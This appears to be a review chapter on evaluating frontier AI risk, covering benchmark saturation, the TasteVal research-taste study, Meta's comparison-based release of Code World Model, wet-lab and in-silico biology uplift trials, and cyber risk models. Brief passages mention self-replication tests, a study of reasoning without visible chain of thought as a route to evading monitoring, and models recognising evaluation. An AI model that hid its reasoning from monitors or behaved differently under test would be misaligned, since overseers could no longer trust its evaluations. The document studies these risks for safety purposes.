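A set of tests takes longer to saturate if it includes tasks far beyond current models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* charts success on cyber tasks from 2023 to 2026 at four levels: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. Once models master the apprentice tasks, evaluators can still measure progress on the expert ones. The levels also make it easier to relate scores to a threat model, since help with apprentice tasks is of little use to an expert attacker but may be very useful to a beginner.

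The institute's autonomy tests measure precursor skills separately from simplified AI research and simplified self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that precursors improve before the abilities they are supposed to warn of, and testing enough models this way can show whether they are right.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) built eight AI research tasks on which the best achievable score is far above what experts reach. *TasteVal* is meant to measure experimental taste, the skill of choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. The model under test describes each experiment to a second AI agent, which runs it and reports back. This agent is the same for every model, and the model under test never writes code for the experiments. A run ends after 40 hours of computing on one H100, an AI chip, or after 120 hours in total.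 Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to work under the same conditions, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline.

The main result is a compute multiplier. If the experts' best run needs 40 GPU hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5's multiplier was 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, while GPT-4's was 0.03. Since December 2025 the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every 3 months, compared with every 14 months before that.

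A second measure from the same runs, the quality of the models' final results regardless of how much computing they used, has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no such acceleration. Extended over a year, the first trend is a 16-fold gain and the second is less than a doubling. Both can be right because research runs tend to have diminishing returns. If twice the computing raises a score by only 15%, then a model that scores 15% higher counts as twice as efficient. The compute multiplier is the more relevant measure of how fast AI could speed up AI research when computing is scarce, but it would be misleading as a measure of whether models now produce much better research.

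Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any single model's multiplier. The eight tasks differ so much that a different selection would change every model's multiplier, but the changes would tend to be in the same direction. A fixed task set is useful because these shared errors cancel when models are compared.

The tasks are also better defined than real research. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057, although with so few tasks neither drop was statistically significant. None of the 540 final submissions they classified contained a component that was new to the literature. The benchmark also doesn't test choosing which problem to work on, which is a large part of research taste. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) came closer to testing this in *TASTE*, where models chose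 between pairs of AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other humans.

### Changes that can pass for progress

A model can score higher than its predecessor because it was run with more effort. Jaffe and Sherburn kept Opus 5.0 from sitting idle while its experiments ran, so it produced far more reasoning. Its estimated efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, equivalent to about 1.4 months of progress on their trend, at 53% more cost. The interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain. A developer that tested last year's model at medium effort and this year's at maximum would attribute to training some of the difference that came from the effort setting.

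Testers should give every model the same tools for a fair comparison, and TasteVal comes close to this by using a fixed coding agent. But to find out what a model can do, they should give it whatever tools suit it best. METR chooses and adjusts the software around a model on a small set of practice tasks before the main test. No single procedure is ideal for both purposes, so a developer that wants both a trend and a lower bound on capability may have to run the test twice.

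Leaked questions are harder to detect. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, so METR recalculated the horizons using only the private ones. Most models' horizons rose or fell by 5% to 10%, but that of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR suspects that this drop, although it looks like the result of a leak, mostly reflects the large effect of a handful of tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and nearly all of the difference came from a few tasks about optimising AI systems, a type of work that Opus 4.6 also does well elsewhere. TasteVal avoids leaks by keeping its tasks secret, but this means that outsiders can't inspect them.

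The statistical analysis can also affect a model's score. In March 2026 METR corrected a curve-fitting error that had inflated recent models' horizons, which lowered them by up to 20%. Even without an error, better results on short tasks can lower a model's horizon. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The real model sometimes fails very easy tasks, and fitting those failures makes the curve shallower, which lengthens the estimated horizon. METR advises taking the wide intervals seriously, and most of the reasonable alternative analyses it tried gave estimates within them.

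### Using comparisons to clear a model

Developers use repeated benchmarks most directly in relative assessments, which let them clear a new model that is consistently weaker than one already judged safe. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers can also clear a model that is about as capable as one that safeguards have made safe, provided they will protect the new model in the same way.

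When a model outscores all its predecessors, comparison with them isn't enough to approve it. The developer may still accept a modest improvement if the model is far from any threshold. Closer to a threshold, the developer should test further, because a small rise on a benchmark could correspond to a large step toward real harm. The developer should also test further when a model gains a new kind of ability, such as interpreting images of laboratory work, even if its general scores are lower than an older model's.

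The next step is usually a bottleneck assessment, which often compares the model with human experts. The developer can err by picking the wrong bottleneck, or by testing each model alone when an attacker could get ideas from one model and working details from another. Better tools may also let a model pass a test after release that it failed before, so the Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers may treat a result as valid only for a limited time.

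### Meta's Code World Model

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes a release decision based almost entirely on a comparison with other models. Code World Model is a programming model with 32 billion parameters. Before releasing its weights for anyone to download, Meta compared it with three open models that people could already download: Qwen3-Coder, gpt-oss-120b and Meta's own Llama 4 Maverick.

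| Test | Code World Model | Best of the other three | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench hacking challenges | 25.0% | 27.5% | – |
| Practice computers fully taken over | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | – |
| Meta's own software exploitation tasks | 1 of 12 | 2 of 12 | – |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols (BioLP-Bench) | 17.7% | 25.0% | – |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 32.7% | 47.4% | 33.0% |
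| Human Pathogens Capabilities Test | 31.2% | 48.1% | 31.0% |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text questions only | 23.8% | 40.7% | 22.0% |

On each of these tests, at least one of the other models did as well or better. Meta concluded that the release was unlikely to add meaningfully to the risk from models already available.

This is fairly persuasive as a claim about marginal risk. Nobody can withdraw the published weights of gpt-oss-120b, so an attacker who wants help with virology has a better option whether or not Meta publishes its model. Correcting some of the errors in the comparison would also strengthen Meta's conclusion. In the hacking tests, gpt-oss-120b sometimes gave general advice instead of carrying out the attack, so its scores probably understate its ability and set the standard for comparison too low.

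But Meta also used the results to place the model in the "moderate" risk band of its own framework, which is a claim about total risk. The hacking scores give that claim some support, because the model took over none of the ten practice computers, even though Meta told it what kinds of weakness to look for and supplied the answer whenever it got stuck on a step. The biology scores give mixed support. Code World Model scored below human experts on most of LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology research tasks, but about as well as experts on the molecular biology, human pathogens and virology tests. A bottleneck assessment that required scores well below expert level on those three tests would not have cleared the model, which passed because other models had scored higher.

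The Frontier Model Forum's version of relative assessment avoids this gap because it starts from an older model that the developer has found to be safe, whereas Meta started from models that were already available. If releasing gpt-oss-120b was a mistake, Meta's argument would still permit the release of a second model that is just as capable and scores nearly twice as well as experts on the virology questions. Each open release raises the level of capability that the argument would permit in the next. Llama 4 Maverick was one of the three models Meta used for comparison, so Meta's own earlier decision helped set that level.

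The marginal claim also has weaknesses. Meta assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models, so it did not test what any of the four models could do after harmful retraining. That assumption is weak because anyone can download the weights, including experts. Scores before retraining don't show which model would improve most. Code World Model is also far smaller than Qwen3-Coder, which has 480 billion parameters, so people who lack the hardware for the larger model may be able to use it. Meta's tests don't measure that difference.

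### After models pass the experts

SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety created the Virology Capabilities Test to measure practical help with laboratory experiments that go wrong. While models did badly on such questions, developers could argue that an obstacle remained. Once a model does better than experts, the developer is in the "zone of ambiguity" that Anthropic described, and comparing scores more carefully can't resolve it. Bottleneck tests look for abilities that are necessary for an attack. Lacking one can be enough to stop an attacker, but an attacker who has it still faces other obstacles, such as obtaining materials and doing the laboratory work by hand.

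The expert baseline is also an odd standard for comparison. People who answer 22% of the questions correctly still work as virologists, which suggests that the test leaves out much of what makes them effective. A model that scores 40% may lack those abilities, and a laboratory trial with novices was needed to examine whether good written answers carry over to laboratory work.

Tests of AI research ability have reached the same point. By February 2026, Anthropic's models had saturated most of the company's autonomy tests, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Anthropic then had to use other evidence, including a survey of employees who used the model, to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily replace its entry-level researchers. METR noted that one respondent had never directly answered a key question. Such a survey may address whether a model could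 replace researchers more directly than a benchmark does, but it is a poor substitute for a fixed set of tasks because employees' expectations change as the models do.

Anthropic stated in its August 2026 risk report that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code added to the company's production systems (reported in Benzinga, 2026). It also stated that AI had made its research significantly faster, though it did not think the speed had doubled. It was less confident in that judgement than before because its most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate. In earlier rounds, a low score on these tests could have been enough to rule out a doubling, but scores are now high, so Anthropic has to estimate the speed of its research by less direct means.

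A saturated test can still show whether a model has passed a level below the test's ceiling. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a test of how long a task OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do without writing out its reasoning, an ability that would make a model harder to monitor. Astra scored so close to the top of the test that its horizon could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour. The researchers' median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, had been that such horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. Even the low end of Astra's range is above 7 minutes, so the test showed that the ability had arrived earlier than forecast, but not how much earlier.

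For stronger models, evaluators are trying measures with no fixed upper limit. In July 2026, METR introduced an "expenditure horizon", based on the point at which an AI agent becomes more expensive than people doing the same work, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. When the task was to speed up the training of a small language model, individual models reached horizons in the low thousands of dollars, compared with an estimated total of $250,000 of human effort. The study covered models up to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but not Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5.

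## Trials that measure what people can do with AI help

Benchmarks test a model working alone, but in most threat models for biological weapons, a person has to ask the model useful questions, notice when an answer is wrong and then carry out the work. Uplift trials therefore test the person and the model together.

The early trials took place entirely on paper. In 2024, OpenAI and the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, each had people plan a biological attack with or without a language model, and neither found a statistically significant difference between the two groups. Such trials were still rare a year later. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covers seven large developers and lists a trial for only one of them, Anthropic.

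### How a trial works

Organisers recruit volunteers, randomly assign them to two groups and give everyone the same task. Both groups can use the internet, but only one can use the model. If people chose their own group, the most technical might all choose the model, and their skill would look like uplift from the model. With random assignment, such differences arise only by chance, and statisticians can calculate how much chance is likely to affect the results.

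Without a comparison group that has internet access but no AI, evaluators couldn't tell whether participants succeeded because the model helped or because the task was easy. Keeping that group away from AI takes some effort, because search engines now show AI-written answers above their results.

Organisers also choose the main outcome in advance and register it publicly. A trial with several tasks, each scored in several ways, produces dozens of comparisons. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, about one in twenty comparisons will appear to show an effect even if the model makes no difference.

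Finally, the trial needs enough people. Its power is the probability that it detects an effect that really exists. If p<sub>1</sub> is the success rate that organisers expect without the model and p<sub>2</sub> the rate with it, a standard formula gives the number of people n that each group needs:

n = (z<sub>α</sub> + z<sub>β</sub>)² × [p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)] / (p<sub>2</sub> − p<sub>1</sub>)²

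The two z values depend on the risks of a false alarm and a missed effect that the organisers will accept. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and 90% power, the first factor is (1.645 + 1.282)², or about 8.57. Each group then needs 86 people to detect a doubling from 20% to 40%, and about 470 to detect a doubling from 5% to 10%. Trials of very hard tasks, which include the tasks that matter most for biological weapons, therefore have to be large.

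### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial yet run in a physical laboratory. (LLMs are large language models, the kind behind chatbots.) Active Site, a research non-profit, ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

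Participants attempted five tasks that together model reverse genetics, the procedure for making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to request from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before an independent statistician split them into groups. The 77 people in the AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Two couriers mixed the samples from both groups before passing them on, so the staff who judged them did not know whose they were. After the trial, the organisers cut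 the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure, because participants had received too little of one ingredient to reach that figure. Nobody analysing the data yet knew who had been in which group, so the change could not have been made to favour either group.

The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA into small rings called plasmids (molecular cloning), and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed all three. The percentages below for individual tasks come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, and everything else comes from Hong and colleagues' paper.

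| Task | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

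None of these differences is statistically significant. Cell culture came closest, and the difference did reach significance among the 128 people who attended nearly every session (80% against 62.5%). That comparison is weaker than it looks because it leaves out people who dropped out after the random split, and because Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without correcting for the number of tests. Still, the AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner, so it is plausible that AI helped somewhat with that task.

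Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI help multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the registered outcome. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. That figure overstates the evidence, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so an early lead can persist through the later steps.

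#### What the null result leaves open

The organisers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, which called for about 75 people per group. The tasks proved far harder than planned, and there were only nine successes in total. Two more in the AI group would have put it ahead. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If AI had tripled the odds, the chance would have been 73%. To have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate, the trial would have needed roughly 350 people in each group.

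The trial is good evidence against the large effect its designers had planned for, but poor evidence against a doubling, which would by itself double the risk along that route. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the effect the designers had planned for with outside forecasts.

The 6.6% is also not an estimate of a novice's chance of making a dangerous virus. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified the cloning, and let people do the tasks separately rather than as one procedure. On the other hand, a determined attacker could take longer than eight weeks.

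The single-task results show that the AI group lost its advantage at cloning. Fourteen people in the AI group and nine in the internet group produced virus, but only four of the fourteen also completed the cloning, compared with five of the nine. Cloning required the models to analyse DNA sequences and recommend fragments and reagents, and they often got these wrong. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner, but requested the correct ones at about the same rate as everyone else.

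### Ten novices at Los Alamos

In an earlier pilot, by contrast, the task was too easy. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, 2025) recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. The participants had three days to insert a plasmid into bacteria and get the bacteria to produce proinsulin, the precursor of insulin. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet.

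Three people with ChatGPT and one without it finished on the first attempt. If ChatGPT made no difference, a split at least that favourable to it would still happen about one time in four. After a second attempt, four people with ChatGPT and three without it had finished, but chemical analysis confirmed the protein for only three with ChatGPT and two without it. Experts helped anyone who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap.

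Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend choosing tasks that almost nobody in the control group can finish, since otherwise there is no room for uplift to appear. The Active Site trial in effect did this, but had the reverse problem because almost nobody in the AI group could finish either. Romero-Severson and colleagues also argue that such studies should record people's mistakes in detail and stop aiming for statistical significance. Their own observations support the case for detailed records. An earlier version of the pilot used a form of ChatGPT that could see and speak, and it kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. But a developer deciding on a release also needs to know how much a model changes the success rate, which can't be determined from detailed notes on ten people.

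### Novices at a computer

AI help has a much larger effect on written and computational tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to models were right over 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those with only the internet.

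Accuracy rose by a factor of about three and a half, which is a very large effect. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the phrase. But 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer in the two groups.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 27.7%, novices without them 5.1%, and experts without them 22.2%. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. On most benchmarks, though, the best model alone scored higher than novices with models. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% and novices with models scored 25.3%.

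Models gave no advantage on one task, a long exercise in designing a virology experiment, where the internet group scored 58.2% and the AI group 53.4%. The organisers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the need to find the right source, the part of the work where models help most. A missing section of the instructions and some refusals by the models also made the result harder to interpret.

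The design was looser than Active Site's. Only the 47 participants who did the programming tasks were assigned at random. The other ten, who did most of the written questions, alternated between working with and without models. Ten people are a small sample from which to generalize about novices, even if they answer many questions, but an effect this large is unlikely to be due to who took part.

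### Trials with trained biologists

Anthropic's trials ask people to write plans, which experts grade. The Future of Life Institute describes a 2025 version in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, with or without help from a version of Claude that lacked safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. According to Zhang and colleagues, notable uplift in trials of this kind contributed to Anthropic's decision to place Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections. This is one of the clearer cases of an uplift trial affecting a release.

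For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic recruited people with more training than in its earlier trials. The system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards, describes a trial with PhD-level biologists who had no background in weapons. They had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

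| Group | Size | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview and a biologist | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and a biologist | 10 | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and a biologist (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

The Mythos Preview group did significantly better than six biologists who had only the internet. Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 failures would be a notable result, and no group's average came near that. The best protocol had two critical failures, so it would not have worked.

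The differences between models are less certain than the effect of having a model at all. Biologists with Opus 4.6 had more critical failures than those with the older Opus 4.5, but this probably doesn't mean that the newer model was worse, because the groups were small and the Opus 4.5 group had four days to use its 16 hours, while the other groups had three.

In a second exercise, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological attack, and graders judged how much the model had helped. The graders found no plan that was both heavily assisted and likely to succeed. Anthropic calls this an uplift trial but describes no comparison group, so the uplift was the graders' estimate.

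The most striking result so far has the same weakness. In June 2026, Anthropic reported an exercise with Claude Mythos 5 in which six biologists, each paired with someone skilled at using language models, designed a defence against an engineered disease of rice. Three of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams outperformed every specialist team, and Anthropic concluded that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But no team worked without the model, so nobody knows how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it. With three teams on each side, the exercise could also have missed a substantial specialist advantage. Graders estimated that the teams' 16 hours of work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, but again there was no measurement to check this estimate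 against.

Small panels remain a problem in later rounds. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a September 2026 outside assessment of chemical and biological testing, agrees with Anthropic that the model probably could not replace the rare expertise needed for a novel weapon. It objects that this conclusion depends on subjective grading by possibly fewer than ten experts, three of them for chemistry.

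### Why the results differ

Accuracy more than tripled in the computer study, while success in the Active Site trial rose by a factor of 1.42, an uncertain estimate. Both used largely the same generation of models, so the choice of models can't explain why the results differ.

The results for single tasks fit poorly with the usual explanation, which is that laboratory skill is hard to learn from text. Participants in both of Active Site's groups did name YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. But biologists normally learn cell culture from a mentor, because it depends on clean technique and a trained eye, and of the three core tasks, novices did best at this one and AI seemed to help with it most reliably. Cloning involves far more work on a screen, yet AI didn't raise its success rate, and people often failed at it because of a wrong answer that looked right.

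A wrong answer matters more in a laboratory procedure than on a question set, where a model that is right half the time gets half the marks. If a procedure has ten steps that must all work, and the advice for each step is right 90% of the time, a person will complete it only about 35% of the time unless they notice and fix the errors, which is hard for novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than complete novices, since they can ask more precise questions and judge the replies. Users may also misjudge how much they are gaining. Several of the experts who tested Mythos Preview for Anthropic thought it helped most where the user knew least, but one warned that people may fail to notice errors outside their own field.

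Skill at using the model matters separately from knowledge of biology. Novices in the computer study often did worse than the models they consulted, and in Anthropic's protocol trial the model did about as well alone as with a biologist. At Active Site, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of an experiment, though the models could examine images. People who used the models heavily were not clearly more successful at cell culture. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that the models would have helped.

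An uplift trial measures the combination of a model and its users' habits. If people learn to use the same model better, or somebody builds a laboratory assistant on top of it, the uplift will grow even if the developer releases no new model.

#### The missing trials with experts

No published trial appears to have measured how much AI helps experts in a physical laboratory. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this is the more important gap, because AI will make experts dangerous before novices. An expert needs help with only one or two steps, while a novice needs help with nearly all of them.

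Novices, by contrast, matter because there are vastly more of them. In the simple risk formula, experts have a high chance of success s but a small number of possible attackers N, while novices have a low s and a large N. A model that helps only experts could add more or less risk than one that helps only novices, and nobody has measured either effect well enough to say which.

Trials with experts are also harder to run. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the Active Site trial, points out in an essay for METR that experts are difficult to recruit, that success is hard to define when the work is new, and that research closer to real weapons needs stricter oversight. Righetti wants researchers to start piloting designs now. Anthropic says it is supporting longer studies of laboratory skill.

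### Trials take longer than releases

Developers usually plan to release a model a few days to a few weeks after its training ends. The Active Site trial took eight weeks in the laboratory and more than a year of dedicated work by a team of four. According to Righetti, developers released four new frontier models during the trial. Participants received two of these, GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, by which time Anthropic had released Opus 4.6.

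The gap has grown since then. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* states that the model could give a malicious actor significant uplift. The September 2026 review still cites the trial of mid-2025 models for evidence from physical laboratories.

Finding people who can organise a trial of this size is harder than funding one. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with $2.9 million for the LAB-Bench benchmark and an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test. Developers can run a benchmark again on every new model, but Righetti notes that models tend to beat the expert scores within months.

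Righetti proposes that researchers run a trial about twice a year, rather than for every release, testing several models together and using the results to check what scores on the faster benchmarks mean. To take invented figures, suppose that models scoring 50% on a virology benchmark raise novices' success rate by 3 percentage points in one trial, and that models scoring 65% raise it by 8 points in a trial six months later. A developer whose next model scores 60% could then, within an afternoon, make a reasonable guess at its uplift.

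Anthropic already does something similar on a small scale. Its human trials took too long to run on the final version of Mythos Preview, so it ran them on an earlier version and used automated tests to argue that the two versions were about equally capable.

The scheme would work less well for a model that scores 80%, which is higher than any model in the trials. New models are usually stronger than earlier ones, so developers would often have to extrapolate beyond the trial results, using benchmarks that may be close to saturation. The trials would also have to be large enough to detect effects that matter for policy. Righetti gives an uplift of 15 percentage points as an example. From a baseline of 6.6%, about 90 people per group would give a 90% chance of detecting it. Detecting smaller effects would take several times as many people. Adding a model to a trial costs little once the laboratory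 is running, but measuring each model's effect separately requires a separate group for each.

Relying on trials held after release requires being able to reverse the release. If a company keeps control of a model and a later trial shows that it helps novices more than expected, the company can tighten the filters. Righetti thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable in that case, provided that misuse is unlikely. He wants developers to have tested safeguards ready before a trial shows that they are needed. This reasoning fails if too much harm could occur between trials, or if the next trial is too far away. It also fails for models whose weights anyone can download, such as Meta's Code World Model, because the developer can't recall the copies if a trial finds substantial uplift six months later.

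## Forecasts and risk models that estimate harm from test results

An uplift trial informs only one part of a harm estimate, the chance that an attempt succeeds. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, note that capability tests alone cannot measure risk and that developers have little guidance on how to use the results in a wider estimate.

Researchers have tried to estimate harm from test results by asking people for numerical estimates. Some break a route to harm into steps and ask experts about each one. Others ask directly how likely the harm would be if a model got a certain test result.

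### Multiplying through the steps

A risk model for ransomware, software that locks a company's files until the company pays, might assume that attackers have to get into the network, spread through it unnoticed and destroy the backups. An analyst uses past attacks to estimate the risk without AI. Then a new AI model solves 60% of a hacking benchmark, and the analyst asks experts how each number in that estimate would change if attackers had an AI model that good. The figures here are invented.

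| Factor | Without AI | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of attackers | 200 | 400 |
| Attempts per group per year | 5 | 5 |
| Chance of getting in | 40% | 80% |
| Chance of then spreading unnoticed | 50% | 75% |
| Chance of then destroying the backups | 5% | 5% |
| Damage per successful attack | $1 million | $1 million |
| Expected damage per year | $10 million | $60 million |

The three chances multiply to 1% without AI and 3% with it. Successful attacks rise from 10 a year to 60, so the model adds $50 million a year in expected damage.

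Destroying the backups is the bottleneck, because an attack can't succeed more than 5% of the time however good models become at the first two steps. If a later model raised the chance of destroying the backups from 5% to 50%, expected damage would rise to $600 million, even if the model's overall benchmark score had barely moved. A developer that has identified the bottleneck can therefore worry most about test results for that step.

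Errors in the factors also multiply. If the experts put each of the six factors 20% too high, the total will be about three times what it should be. Errors of that size in random directions would partly cancel, typically putting the total off by a factor of about 1.6. But an expert who overrates AI at one step may well overrate it at the others, so the errors may not cancel.

A separate mistake is to treat the steps as independent. Suppose an attack has ten steps and attackers complete each one half the time. If the steps are independent, about one attack in 1,000 succeeds. If attackers who complete one step always complete the rest, half succeed. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, reports that most current risk models assume independence and seldom have good grounds for it. An AI model that writes good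 malware is probably also good at hiding it. Estimating the dependencies between factors takes a lot of work, since five factors form 10 pairs and ten factors form 45.

### From hacking scores to damage

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of this kind in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, covering attacks from an amateur's phishing emails to espionage by a leading state. They took the attack steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics, and the test scores from two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. To reduce the independence problem, they asked for estimates of the probability of each step succeeding, given success at the previous step and a particular benchmark result.

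Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited made the estimates for ransomware attacks on small companies. Each expert imagined a model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a certain difficulty. For each factor, they then gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their level of confidence in that range. Each expert made 50 sets of estimates, covering ten factors at five levels of difficulty. The experts discussed their disagreements in a session run by superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) and then estimated everything again. Murray and colleagues repeatedly drew random values from each expert's ranges and multiplied them to get a spread of possible damages.

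Repeating this for the other eight scenarios would have taken too long, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. In seven of the nine scenarios, expected damage was higher with the best AI of late 2025 than without AI. It was lower for espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. The rationale in the simulated answers was that AI tools could slow skilled attackers down or mislead them. But part of the drop was an artefact of the simulated answers having narrower ranges than the baseline, which cut off the rare, very expensive attacks that pull the average up.

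Humans and simulated experts both worked on the small-company scenario. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and once the estimates were multiplied together, the two groups' figures for the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. Some of the human answers were also odd, with one person giving a figure three times lower than the no-AI baseline, apparently without noticing the baseline, and another giving the same answer at every level of difficulty. Jackson and colleagues, who include Murray, add that using an AI model to estimate the danger of AI models is circular, and could become less trustworthy as models get better at recognising when they are being evaluated.

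Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, which seems right. They assume that attackers get past every safeguard, and they don't model in detail how defenders would respond. Their estimates also stop at the hardest task in the benchmark, so once models solve every task, a better model gets the same risk estimate as its predecessor.

### A worm with one bottleneck

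A simpler model can be easier to check. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) covers a single threat, programs that copy themselves from computer to computer and destroy data. The two worst cases, both in 2017, were WannaCry, which caused roughly $1 billion in damage, and NotPetya, which caused roughly $10 billion. Both relied on exploits, or methods of breaking into software, that the US National Security Agency had developed and a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked. The attacks came within three months of the leak, which is unusually good evidence that the exploits had been the bottleneck.

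For each of five classes of attacker, Halstead and Righetti multiply the probability that the class could launch such a worm by the probability that someone in it would want to. If the result for class i is p<sub>i</sub>, the chance of at least one attack in a year is

P = 1 − (1 − p<sub>1</sub>)(1 − p<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − p<sub>5</sub>).

If one class has a 10% chance, another has 20% and the rest have none, the probability of at least one attack, P, is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%. Multiplying P by the damage an attack would do gives the expected damage from the first attack. The researchers leave out later attacks because the first one might prompt better defences or inspire imitators, and they saw no good way to model either effect.

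They then asked cybersecurity experts and superforecasters to suppose a study had found that AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to write exploits of this quality within three months. Respondents also assumed that anyone could download the model and that it had no safeguards. Under these assumptions, the median expert's probability of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 rose from about 12% to 41%, and the median superforecaster's from about 5% to 15%. The stepwise model's estimate of the extra expected damage was roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Only 17 to 21 people answered each round, and the top of each 90% interval from the stepwise model is 10 to 100 times the bottom.

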